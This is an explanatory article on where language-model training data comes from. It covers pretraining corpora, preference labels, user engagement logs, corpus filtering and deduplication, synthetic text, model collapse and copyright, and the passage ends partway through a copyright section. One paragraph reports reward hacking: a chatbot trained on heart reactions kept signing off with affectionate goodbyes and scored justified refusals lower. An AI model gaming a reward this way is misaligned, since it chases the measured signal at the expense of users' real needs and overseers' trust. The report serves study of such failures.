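# Training Data Sources for Large Language Models: Curated Text, Human Preference Labels and User Behaviour Compared

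## What a language model learns from, and at which stage

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it by using data to set its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, rather than by writing rules for what it should produce. The data comes from three main sources. A corpus is a large collection of text, most of which people wrote for other purposes. A preference label is a person's judgment of which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better, and developers usually pay for it. Engagement data records what users do in a service, such as clicking, continuing, returning or reacting. Search engines, social networks and shops have long depended mainly on engagement data. Developers first trained language models on text and later added the other two sources.

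### From raw text to an assistant

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes an error, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The error is about 3.0 if *p* is 5% and about 0.7 if *p* is 50%. The procedure adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the error, and repeats this across the whole corpus. This stage can use far more data than any other because the next token in the text serves as the label, so nobody has to label the data.

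Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text, counted after cleaning and removing duplicates. Two shorter stages follow with the same next-token objective. The first, "midtraining", adds 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material, with a heavy share of mathematics, code and question answering. In the second, the model trains on another 50 to 100 billion tokens of mostly long documents so that it learns to handle long inputs.

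The result is a base model. Ask it a question and it may answer, or it may write four more questions in the same style, because exam papers look like that. But it already holds a good deal of knowledge. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model gets 57.6% on MedMCQA and 53.8% on MedQA, two multiple-choice tests built from medical exams on which guessing would score a quarter or less. At that point no annotator had rated any of its answers. (It is not quite a score for raw web text, as Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put some instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining.)

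Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the team collects demonstrations (prompts paired with good responses) and trains the model to predict the responses token by token. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the effect as a skew in the next-token probabilities towards following instructions. The datasets are small compared with those used in pretraining, with thousands to millions of examples according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). People can write the demonstrations, or another model can. Training on another model's outputs is a form of distillation, and Olmo 3's dataset includes such synthetic examples.

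Preference tuning comes next. Each training example is a prompt with a better and a worse response, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. The Olmo 3 team constructed these pairs itself instead of collecting judgments from paid annotators. The more traditional method collects those judgments, trains a reward model to predict them, and uses the reward model's score in the next stage.

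In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and the procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires a way to score responses, but nobody has to supply the right one. Scoring is easy for mathematics and code, where a short program can check the answer or run tests, but not for a request like "explain this to my mother". *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) notes that simple rules often fail to capture complex human preferences, which is the standard reason for training a reward model on people's judgments.

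It is still unclear how many human judgments this takes. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model for its V4 series. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model itself grades responses to hard-to-check tasks using rubrics (written lists of criteria), which requires only a minimal set of human annotations. By contrast, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published a few months later by the chip maker Nvidia, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback with newly collected preference data.

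Post-training can improve a model's performance substantially. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the Olmo 3 base model scores 43.8% and the finished reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scores 96.2%. The test conditions differ, so the exact gap means little, but it is large. The base model had learned the mathematics in some form but could not reliably use it.

Most of the computing still goes into pretraining. The first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Pretraining and its two follow-up stages took 47 of those days, and post-training took 9. Ettinger and colleagues put the rental price at $2.75 million. The 9 days somewhat understate post-training, because the team later ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors to produce version 3.1.

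Olmo 3's recipe ends there, but a company with a popular product can go on to train on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took a finished Llama 3.1 model through 15 versions for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, the team sampled new conversations from each release, paid annotators to judge responses, trained reward models on the judgments and on user behaviour, and used both to build the next version. The aim is a data flywheel, a loop in which more users yield more data, which improves the service and attracts more users.

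### One question in three sources

Suppose someone who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug and ACE inhibitor, has a sore back and wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe. This example is invented, but developers train on each kind of record below.

A pretraining corpus can include a pharmacology textbook that says ibuprofen and similar painkillers can weaken the effect of ACE inhibitors and, in some patients, harm the kidneys. During pretraining, the model learns to predict this sentence like any other text. To give "kidneys" a high probability at the right point across many textbooks, leaflets and exam papers that word the fact differently, the model must store something that functions as knowledge of the interaction. The corpus also contains wrong versions of the fact, and the training objective does not distinguish them from correct ones. The textbook sentence also doesn't show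 the model how to answer a worried person with a sore back who asks about taking ibuprofen.

To collect a preference label, a developer has a model write two responses to a prompt and asks an annotator to choose between them. Suppose response A tells the user that ibuprofen is fine for most people, while response B explains a drug interaction and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. The annotator picks B. The stored record consists of the prompt, the two responses and the choice, so nearly all the pharmacology in it came from the model. An annotator who had never heard of the interaction might well have picked A because it was shorter. The record adds a ranking of two responses the model is liable to write, which no textbook contains. It doesn't include the reason for the choice, and if the annotator judges the responses equal, it contains no ranking either. *ResponseRank* (2025)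 reports that about 26% of the judgments are ties in MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people judged each pair.

Suppose the same user sees response B in a live product and, ninety seconds later, types "ok but can I take one tonight?" The log records that the response was shown and that the user wrote again. Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict almost exactly this event, a further message within ten minutes, which they treat as a sign of an engaging response. That is reasonable for chatting with a fictional character. For the ibuprofen question, the second message may well mean that response B never gave a plain answer, but it could also mean that the user was satisfied and had thought of something else. The log entry would be the same in both cases. If the user had closed the app instead, the entry would not show whether they got what they needed or gave up and took the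 pill.

Of these records, only the log comes from real users with real needs, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Shopping logs are somewhat easier. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) uses one in which each item is labelled as an exposure, click, add-to-cart or order, and an order shows fairly clearly what somebody wanted.

The follow-up message is implicit feedback, which a developer infers from what the user does. A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a rating the user chooses to give. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the heart reactions in Meta's chatbot implicit, but a user has to press and hold a message to leave one, which makes it explicit in the ordinary sense. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret but much scarcer, and only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. Implicit feedback is plentiful but noisy. It includes accidental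 clicks, which the recommender in *Recurrent Preference Memory for Efficient Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to filter out. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and kept annotators' preferences as the main reward.

A log also doesn't record what the user would have done after response A. To find out, services run an A/B test, in which they assign users at random to two versions and compare the outcomes. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of the traffic for a week. Because the assignment is random, services can attribute a difference larger than random variation to the version.

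Training a model against any score invites reward hacking, in which the model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Han and colleagues trained a Llama model partly on the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart. In a live A/B test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts. When this training was pushed too far, the model kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the training presumably rewarded goodbyes. The same reward model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely react warmly to a refusal. It could also give a careful answer about ibuprofen a lower score for the same reason.

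### How much of each there is

The largest behaviour logs belong to recommendation systems. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, describe a Netflix model that is trained like a language model but predicts a user's next event instead of the next token. Each training cycle uses 2 trillion "behaviour tokens", or roughly 2 trillion events, because the team packs each event into a single token. Netflix repeats the training regularly as tastes and the catalogue change.

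The training corpus in Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) falls between those of Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V4 in size. Human judgments are far fewer. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) uses 150,000 manually labelled examples, each of which required a person to read three responses.

| Source of data | Where | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Ettinger and colleagues | 5.9 trillion tokens |
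| Corpus | *Nemotron 3 Super* | 25 trillion tokens |
| Corpus | *DeepSeek-V4* | 32 and 33 trillion tokens for two models |
| Preference labels | MultiPref, in *ResponseRank* | 10,461 pairs, four judgments each, 227 annotators |
| Preference labels | *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators* | 150,000 prompts, three ranked responses each |
| Preference labels, mostly from models | Liu and colleagues | 26 million pairs, kept from 40 million |
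| Engagement data, chatbot | Han and colleagues | 1 million labelled messages |
| Engagement data, video service | Xu and colleagues | 2 trillion events per training cycle |

The units are not comparable across rows. Of the 26 million pairs, only roughly one million came from the part of the project with human annotators, and models labelled many of those as well. The rest went through automatic filtering with no people involved. Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts in their training set of one million chatbot messages to 10%, so it contains about 100,000 hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, it takes around 100 million messages to collect that many.

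### How much companies disclose

Developers publish little about their data, and less about the parts that might give them an advantage. *DeepSeek-V4* discloses more than most, but it lists the kinds of text in its corpus without giving the share of each. Ettinger and colleagues complain that the leading open work on reinforcement learning builds on models whose developers do not reveal their pretraining data. Most data purchases are also private, so Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, had to rely on announcements, company filings and press reports. Meta's two papers disclose an unusual amount about engagement data, but they give percentage changes instead of levels, and Han and colleagues blanked out the numbers on a key chart.

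Much of the evidence about what each stage does comes from open models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, included OLMo and Apertus because their training data are known and their developers had released a version after each stage. Nvidia is partly open in the same way, and released the base model, the finished model, the reward model and some of the datasets with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The models in *Represented but misread* have only 4 to 12 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for the larger DeepSeek-V4, so its results may not hold for models that large.

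Anyone with enough computing power can download Olmo 3's corpus and train on it again. Outsiders can't repeat experiments on engagement data in this way, because only Meta, for example, can run an A/B test on WhatsApp. What they know about training on user behaviour therefore depends largely on the experiments that companies choose to publish.

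## Assembling a text corpus

Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, started as 252.6 billion web documents, of which about 3.2 billion, just over 1%, reached the final pretraining mix. Developers of other large corpora follow much the same steps. They collect pages, extract the text, identify its language, filter out obvious junk with rules, remove duplicates, score the rest for quality and decide how much of each kind to use. The settings vary far more than the steps, and a badly chosen setting can remove good mathematics or most of the text in a small language without the developers noticing.

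### Testing a change on small models

Developers use ablation tests to find out whether a choice about the data, such as adding a filter, improves the model. They train two small models that differ only in that choice and compare their scores. Reading a sample of pages can show whether a filter removes junk, but not whether removing it helps the model. For Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), a corpus of text from PDF files, each test model had 1.67 billion parameters and trained on 36 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of a full training run.

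Ettinger and colleagues used a less compute-intensive test to choose Olmo 3's midtraining data. They trained two copies of a partly trained model for another 10 billion tokens each, one on web text alone and the other on an equal mix of web text and the dataset being tested. One dataset they tested this way consisted of Reddit threads that GPT-4o mini had rewritten as multiple-choice questions.

| Test | Web text only | Half rewritten Reddit threads |
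|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| ARC (school science) | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| Minerva (harder mathematics) | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 16.0 | 14.5 |

The threads raised scores on multiple-choice exams and slightly lowered them in mathematics. The team kept the threads, at 5.9% of the midtraining mix. Results are often mixed like this, so "better data" usually means better on a particular list of tests. Differences of a point or so can also be noise. Very small models do no better than chance on hard tests, so Ettinger and colleagues measured the probability a small model gives to the right answer, which rises well before the model starts choosing it.

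### Collecting the pages

Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated web crawls. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues describe how they turned 96 of its snapshots into 15 trillion tokens. Many later teams have reused the FineWeb methods or those of DataComp-LM, another 2024 project, whose corpus is called DCLM.

A developer can also run its own crawler. Ettinger and colleagues crawled academic sites and collected 238 million distinct PDFs. Their crawler skipped paywalled pages and obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a site lists what crawlers may not fetch. Or a developer can combine collections whose origin it knows. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including court decisions, patents, old books and transcripts of 470,000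 hours of YouTube video.

A crawl can lose text before any filtering begins. Until March 2025, Common Crawl kept only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of each file. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured the effect on 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl with complete copies available. The limit truncated 23% of the documents, which were longer and held 63% of the text. Two standard parsers recovered only 1.4% and 11.4% of that text from the truncated files. The limit is now five mebibytes, which would still truncate files holding 30% of the text.

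Hugging Face tried to download 303 million incomplete PDFs again from their original addresses. It retrieved 162 million files, of which 137 million passed a check that they were PDFs. Many of the older links were dead.

Most published survival rates count documents, so they don't show how much of the text survives filtering. In Foppiano's sample, 3% of the documents hold half the tokens. A filter that removes 3% of the documents could therefore remove anywhere from almost none of the tokens to half of them.

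### Extracting the text

A web page's HTML mixes the article with menus, cookie notices and advertisements. Common Crawl supplies ready-made plain text, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, rejected it because it still contained menus, and ran its own extractor on the raw pages. The choice of extractor also affects how much high-quality text is left after filtering. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared two extractors on 13 Common Crawl snapshots and judged their output equally good, but after filtering, jusText yielded 104 billion tokens that a quality classifier rated highly, while Trafilatura yielded 80 billion.

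Some junk gets through any extractor. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which prepared 20.7 trillion tokens by much the same steps, still found advertisements and navigation bars in filtered pages and trained a model to detect them line by line.

Text is much harder to extract from PDFs. A PDF is a list of drawing commands (put this letter here, draw a line there) that doesn't specify which column to read first. Software that reads the commands directly processes more than ten pages a second on one ordinary processor core, but it handles tables and formulas poorly and fails on scans. A vision model that transcribes an image of each page produces better text, at about five pages a second on an H100, a far more expensive chip. Hugging Face could not afford to use the vision model on every file, so it trained a small classifier to identify the files that needed it, and sent 369 million of 1.29 billion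 to the model.

The vision model also generated fluent but generic paragraphs that did not appear on the page. This happened on about 0.1% of pages, which were either blank or contained only graphics. The false text always began with "The", so the team could search for it.

### Identifying the language

A small classifier assigns each document a language and a confidence score, and the developer sets the minimum score for keeping a document. Su and colleagues set it at 0.3 for English. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a 2-trillion-token English corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, used 0.5. FineWeb used 0.65, and *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of crawled documents pass that threshold. The FineWeb2 team built its multilingual corpus from the other 60%.

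Thresholds are hard to set for small languages because there is too little text to run an ablation. For FinePDFs, Hugging Face had a larger model check 20,000 samples per language and weighted precision far above recall. A threshold was acceptable if at least 90% of the documents it let through were in the right language, even if it let through only 10% of the documents in that language. This is a sensible way to keep English out of a small corpus, but it can discard most of a small language's text. No threshold met the standard for a few languages, including Dagbani, a Ghanaian language, so Hugging Face dropped them as separate languages.

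### Applying rules

Rules filter out spam and broken pages using simple measurements, such as a page's length, its share of symbols and how often its text repeats. These rules, a blocklist of web addresses and the English filter together removed 84.6% of Olmo 3's web documents, leaving 38.8 billion.

Developers tuned most of these rules on general web text, and they work poorly on technical pages. One common rule drops a page if fewer than 80% of its characters are letters, so a page full of formulas fails. Li and colleagues lowered that figure to 26%, loosened two other rules and removed five. They also exempted pages that a classifier had labelled as mathematics, science or code. The conventional rules kept 32.6% of a set of 39.1 billion documents, while the revised rules kept 87.3% of the same set. Some of the extra documents were low quality, since a quality model then removed about a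 third of what the looser rules had let through.

Su and colleagues found that the usual filters removed 18% of the tokens a quality classifier rated highly, so they applied the filters only to documents with low scores. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) tried a similar exemption for a corpus of European Portuguese, but it kept only 0.4% more documents.

### Removing duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find because a hash function turns each document into a short number, and identical documents always get the same number. Exact copies made up 67% of the documents that Olmo 3's rules had kept.

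Finding near-duplicates, such as copies of a press release on forty sites, each with a different footer, requires a measure of similarity. A common one is the number of distinct runs of five consecutive words that two documents share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. Suppose a page has 500 such runs, all different. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the old and new versions share 495 of 505 runs, a similarity of 0.98. Changing 14 scattered words lowers the similarity to about 0.75, and changing 33 lowers it to about 0.5.

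Comparing every pair among billions of documents is impractical, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. It applies a hash function to every run in a document and keeps only the smallest result. For two documents with similarity *s*, the smallest results match with probability *s*. Each distinct run across the two documents is equally likely to give the smallest result, and the results match when both documents contain that run.

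A common setting, which the MoganBert-TR team used, repeats this with 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8. The method flags two documents if all 8 results match in at least one group. For a single group, that happens with probability *s*⁸. All 14 groups fail with probability (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, so the method catches the pair with probability

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

At *s* = 0.75, *s*⁸ is about 0.10 and 0.90¹⁴ is about 0.23, so the method catches about 77% of such pairs and would miss the page with 14 changed words nearly a quarter of the time. It catches 5% of pairs at *s* = 0.5 and practically all of them at 0.9.

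Hugging Face switched to 32 groups of 10 hashes for PDFs because they are longer. With this setting, the calculated chance of matching two documents is 84% at a similarity of 0.75 and 3% at 0.5. The cut-off is sharper, but each document needs 320 hashes instead of 112.

The table gives the share of documents that survived each step in three corpora, before the final selection by quality.

| Step | Olmo 3 web pages | CuraWeb | FinePDFs, English part |
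|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 15% (with language and address filters) | 87% | hardly used |
| Exact duplicates | 33% | 22% | 62% |
| Near-duplicates | 77% | 34% | 66% |
| Model that removes bad writing or spam | not at this stage | 68% | 86% |
| Whole process | 3.8% | 3.5% | 36% |

The two web corpora end up almost equally small, but filtering rules and deduplication remove very different shares of each, partly because the steps run in a different order. Olmo 3 applies its rules first, so they remove every copy of a junk page that appears a hundred times. CuraWeb starts with exact deduplication, which removes all but one of those copies before the rules are applied. Ettinger and colleagues also searched for near-duplicates separately in 32 parts of the corpus. If they split it at random, about 32 of a page's thousand near-copies would remain, one in each part.

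Deduplication by word matching misses pages that share a template. One of the largest sources in FinePDFs was a site with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records, which presumably survived because the names differed. Li and colleagues compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and found clusters of tax calculators and colour-code pages that ran to hundreds of thousands of documents. This step removed another 19% of their documents, and in an ablation, the model trained without it scored lower. But even among pairs with an embedding similarity of 0.99 or more, 37.5% were not real duplicates. Requiring several matches before deleting a document reduced that only to 28%.

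### Scoring quality

Simple rules cannot distinguish a good explanation from a fluent advertisement, so developers train classifiers to do it. For FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, a large model scored a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small model was trained to predict those scores with less computation. DataComp-LM trained its classifier to find text that resembles good answers to questions, using instruction data and popular posts from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations as its good examples. Ettinger and colleagues followed DataComp-LM but added chatbot conversations to the good examples. They then sorted their pages into 24 topics with 20 quality levels each, so they could decide later how much to take from each of the 480 groups.

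FineWeb-Edu and DCLM each discard around 90% of the text, which Su and colleagues thought too wasteful for long training runs. They scored every page with three classifiers and kept the highest score, because each classifier on its own missed most of the good pages. To test the scores, they continued training partly trained models on pages from each quality level. They then compared whole corpora by training models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The training mixes differed only in their web text, which made up 73% of each mix.

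| Web text | Distinct real tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 trillion | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 1.0 trillion | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, all | 4.4 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 0.6 trillion | 59.0 | 60.1 |

Strict selection gives better results in a run of this length. The full corpus only matches DCLM on MMLU, but it has over four times as much distinct text, which matters to a developer who plans to train on 15 trillion tokens.

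Li and colleagues ran a newer comparison, training 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. Models trained on CuraWeb averaged 48.1, compared with 46.3 for DCLM, 45.7 for Nemotron-CC, 45.3 for Dolma 3 and 44.3 for FineWeb-Edu. Both teams found their own corpus best. The results may still be right, but a buyer should repeat the comparison on tests that resemble the intended use.

The choice of tests can also determine which filter looks best. Hugging Face tried several classifiers on its PDFs. Filtering for cleanly extracted text removed 64% of the documents and barely improved the results, while filtering for school-level teaching material removed 93.5% and worked best. Hugging Face suspects the teaching-material filter came out ahead partly because none of the tests requires expert knowledge.

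### Choosing the mix

Developers rarely train on text in the proportions they find it. They give each source or topic a weight, which they can choose in several ways. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, with 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens each, on different random mixes. Their rule of thumb was five models per topic or source, or about 120 models for 24 topics. They fitted a formula that predicts each test result from the mix, then picked the mix with the best predicted average. For web pages, the chosen mix gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software. In a check on models with a billion parameters, it improved the average result, but results on 13 of the 54 tests got slightly worse.

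Kandpal and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained one model on each of their larger sources, then raised the weights of the sources whose models did well and lowered the others. Setting the weights automatically did not improve on their own judgment. Some adjustment like this seems necessary, because the largest sources aren't always the most useful. Their second largest source, for example, is patents, which are repetitive and written in an unusual style.

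Olmo 3's final mix is 76% web pages, 14% PDFs and 7% code. Most of the rest is mathematical pages and papers. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

### How much text there is, and how often to repeat it

Cleaned public text is scarcer than the size of the raw crawl suggests. Su and colleagues obtained 4.4 trillion distinct English tokens from 99 Common Crawl snapshots, and Ettinger and colleagues obtained 8.1 trillion from 104. The archives were nearly the same, so most of the gap must come from how the two teams extracted, filtered and deduplicated the text. FinePDFs adds about 3 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. These figures understate the stock of all public text, since Common Crawl misses parts of the web and cuts off long files. Still, Hugging Face considers the archive's web pages "effectively exhausted". One of the DeepSeek-V4 models was trained on 33 trillion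 tokens, and to reach that total a developer has to add other languages, its own crawls, licensed text, repeated text or model-written text.

Repeating text is the easiest of these methods. Su and colleagues cite experiments in which repeated text became less useful than fresh text after about four passes. Developers mostly stay near that number. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports two or three passes over its code datasets. Ettinger and colleagues allow up to seven passes over their best web pages. In one experiment, they needed 250 billion training tokens from a pool of a trillion. Repeating the top 5% of the pool several times and adding single copies of the next-best text worked better than using the top quarter once.

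Kandpal and colleagues planned their data mix for a trillion training tokens, with at most six passes over any source. They then trained a second model on the same mix for 2 trillion tokens, which meant up to 16 passes over some sources. That 7-billion-parameter model was still competitive with Llama 2 and others of the same size and training budget. The researchers expect that a mix designed for 2 trillion tokens would have produced a better model.

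Ready-made corpora also contain repeated text, so their token counts overstate how much distinct text they hold. Su and colleagues estimate that only 1.0 trillion of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens are distinct, so training on the corpus once amounts to almost four passes over its distinct text. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combined DCLM with FineWeb-Edu without removing the overlap between them. Corpora for smaller languages have the same problem. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil model, dropped a well-known Indian-language corpus because only 31% of the tokens in a sample survived near-duplicate removal.

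### Rewriting text and inventing it

A model can also rewrite pages, so that the next model trains on the same facts in different words. Su and colleagues produced 1.9 trillion tokens this way. They used a 12-billion-parameter model to clean up low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia and to turn high-quality pages into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia extended this to pages one level below high quality and produced another 2.1 trillion tokens.

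*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of rewriting make web pages better training data. Each test model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens. For each kind of rewriting, half the tokens came from good FineWeb pages and half from rewritten versions of such pages. Each model's score is an average over 12 tests.

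| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb pages with low educational scores | 8.83 |
| SYNTH (fully synthetic) | 10.03 |
| Cosmopedia (fully synthetic) | 10.33 |
| FineWeb pages with high educational scores | 11.82 |
| The same, half rewritten as extracts of knowledge | 11.81 |
| The same, half rewritten in Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| DCLM | 13.77 |
| FineWeb, half rewritten as questions and answers | 14.58 |
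| FineWeb, half rewritten as mathematical problems | 15.31 |

Niklaus and colleagues use DCLM's score as their baseline, and most of the older rewriting methods do not beat it. For a developer who already has the good FineWeb pages, 11.82 is a more useful baseline, and nearly all of those methods beat it. Ettinger and colleagues reached a similar ranking. They found that only the questions and answers were worth using among the kinds of rewritten text in Nemotron-CC.

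Question-and-answer data looks a lot like the tests, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. Ettinger and colleagues kept such data out of the main pretraining stage partly because it has an outsized effect on test scores.

The rewriting model can be small. With the mathematical prompt, text from a model with 1 billion parameters scored 15.31, while text from one with 27 billion scored 14.76. A model with 270 million parameters was too weak, and its text scored 13.80. A more complicated prompt that has the model plan before it rewrites needed a model with about 4 billion parameters.

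Fully synthetic text, which a model writes from prompts without a page to rewrite, did worse. Both datasets tested were better than bad web pages but worse than good ones. A model rewriting a page can take facts from it, but without a page it has to rely on what it learned in training. Only two datasets were tested, though, and other ways of generating text from prompts may work better.

### Model collapse

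If models learn from text that other models wrote, errors and omissions could build up over generations, which researchers call model collapse. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument that a model reproduces common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so its output is a little less varied than the text it learned from. The next model learns from that output and produces text that is less varied still.

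Rare words can disappear when a model trains on another model's output. Suppose a dialect word appears in one document in 10,000, and a perfectly accurate model writes 10,000 documents. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. If none does, and the next model trains only on those documents, the word is lost permanently. Real models tend to favour common words, so they lose rare ones faster.

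Jarvis and colleagues add that synthetic text may make further data less useful. In one theoretical model they discuss, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as much data if all of it is real, and a hundred times as much if a tenth of it is synthetic. In some of the work they review, a synthetic share as low as 1% is harmful at large enough scale.

The main reply is that the most dramatic failures come from experiments in which each generation's output *replaces* the earlier data, whereas developers keep the old pages and add to them. In the example above, the word would survive in the original documents. Jarvis and colleagues accept that the "replace" set-up is unrealistic and that the theoretical model may be pessimistic. They worry more about narrowing than about models that end up writing gibberish.

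Current practice also seems to conflict with a 1% limit. Almost half of the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC is synthetic, and that part scored highest in Su and colleagues' comparison. The rewritten half of Niklaus and colleagues' mixes also helped. However, those experiments cover a single generation, in which a model rewrites human pages that the developers have selected. They provide little evidence about the tenth generation, or about machine-written pages that a crawler picks up unlabelled. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that such material made up roughly 30% of the internet in 2025.

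The tests are also mostly English exams and everyday reasoning, so scores could rise even as rare words and dialects disappeared. Small languages are most at risk, because it takes much less generated text to outweigh what their speakers wrote. Keeping dated copies of older crawls is a cheap precaution.

### How faults show

Test questions leak into a corpus when people post them or when someone builds a training dataset out of them. Ettinger and colleagues searched their midtraining data for runs of words from their tests and checked whether the surrounding text also matched. They found complete test sets inside existing datasets. They then trained one model with the leaks and one without. The clean model scored substantially lower on some tests, including the reading comprehension tests DROP and SQuAD, so the leaks had probably inflated those scores. The cleaning also removed more than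 60,000 legitimate training examples for DROP, which may explain part of the difference on that test. GSM8K had leaked completely too, yet the clean model did better on it, perhaps because the leaked copies used a different format from the test. Finding a leak is therefore a reason to doubt a score, but it doesn't establish how much the leak changed it. The team concentrated this search on the later training stages, so the 5.9-trillion-token pretraining mix may well contain leaks too.

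A filter that favours one style also changes the balance of topics. In samples of 50 million documents, the three largest topics made up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu and 26.5% of CuraWeb. Li and colleagues label every document by topic before filtering, so they can see what each step removes. An unbalanced corpus can also lead to uneven test scores. Kandpal and colleagues' models do well on science exams but badly on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, probably because openly licensed text contains few personal blogs and little about hobbies or sport.

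Quality classifiers can also fail on text that differs from what they learned from. Nvidia translated pages from nine languages into English for Nemotron 3 Nano, and noticed only after training had begun that its classifiers were giving high scores to translated advertisements and small talk.

The loss of languages and dialects is the hardest fault to detect, because it doesn't change English test scores. It helps to count the text in each language and dialect at every step, and to look for sources beyond the usual crawl. Fine PT-PT Web draws on Arquivo.pt, Portugal's national web archive. Blocking unwanted addresses left 3.4 billion documents. Text extraction reduced these to 1.7 billion, rule-based filtering to 731 million, and duplicate removal to 148 million. The resulting corpus contains 51 times as many tokens from Arquivo.pt as the training data for GlórIA, an earlier Portuguese model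 that used the archive as a minor source.

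## Obtaining the right to use text

Copyright protects most writing automatically, from textbooks to blog posts, and a developer can't train on text without copying it. Unless the text is in the public domain, the developer needs either permission or a legal exception. The cleaning steps described above don't check whether a developer may lawfully use a page.

| Route | What it allows | Cost | Main risk |
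|---|---|---|---|
| Public-domain and openly licensed text | Any use of public-domain text, and use of the rest on the licence's terms | Finding and checking it | Wrong licence labels, gaps in coverage |
| Scraping under fair use or a text-mining exception | Copying without permission, if the courts agree | Crawling, and possibly lawyers | Damages for every work copied |
| Bulk licence | Use of an archive or feed, usually for a fixed term | Typically millions of dollars a year | The seller may not hold all the rights |
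| Per-work licence | Use of chosen titles | $5,000 a book in the best-known deal | Far too expensive for a whole corpus |
| Payment per crawl | Fetching a page | Whatever the site charges | Payment may not cover training |

Public-domain text, which includes works by the US federal government and books published in the United States before 1931, is the safest to use. Openly licensed text is nearly as safe, but people sometimes upload other people's work under a licence they had no right to grant. Many open licences also require credit to the author, and it is unclear how a model would give it. Kandpal and colleagues trained their models only on public-domain and openly licensed text, but few developers of large models do the same.

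### Fair use in the United States

US law has no specific exception for AI training, so developers rely on fair use, a general defence to copyright claims. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. A "transformative" use, meaning one that serves a new purpose, helps the defendant on the first factor.

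In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied this test to chatbots, and both found for the developer on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered training separately from how Anthropic obtained its books. He found training highly transformative, and the authors did not claim that Claude gave users copies of their work. They complained that training would help people produce competing books, but Alsup thought the same was true of teaching schoolchildren to write. He ruled that buying and scanning printed books was also fair use, but that downloading millions of books from pirate sites to build a permanent library was not.

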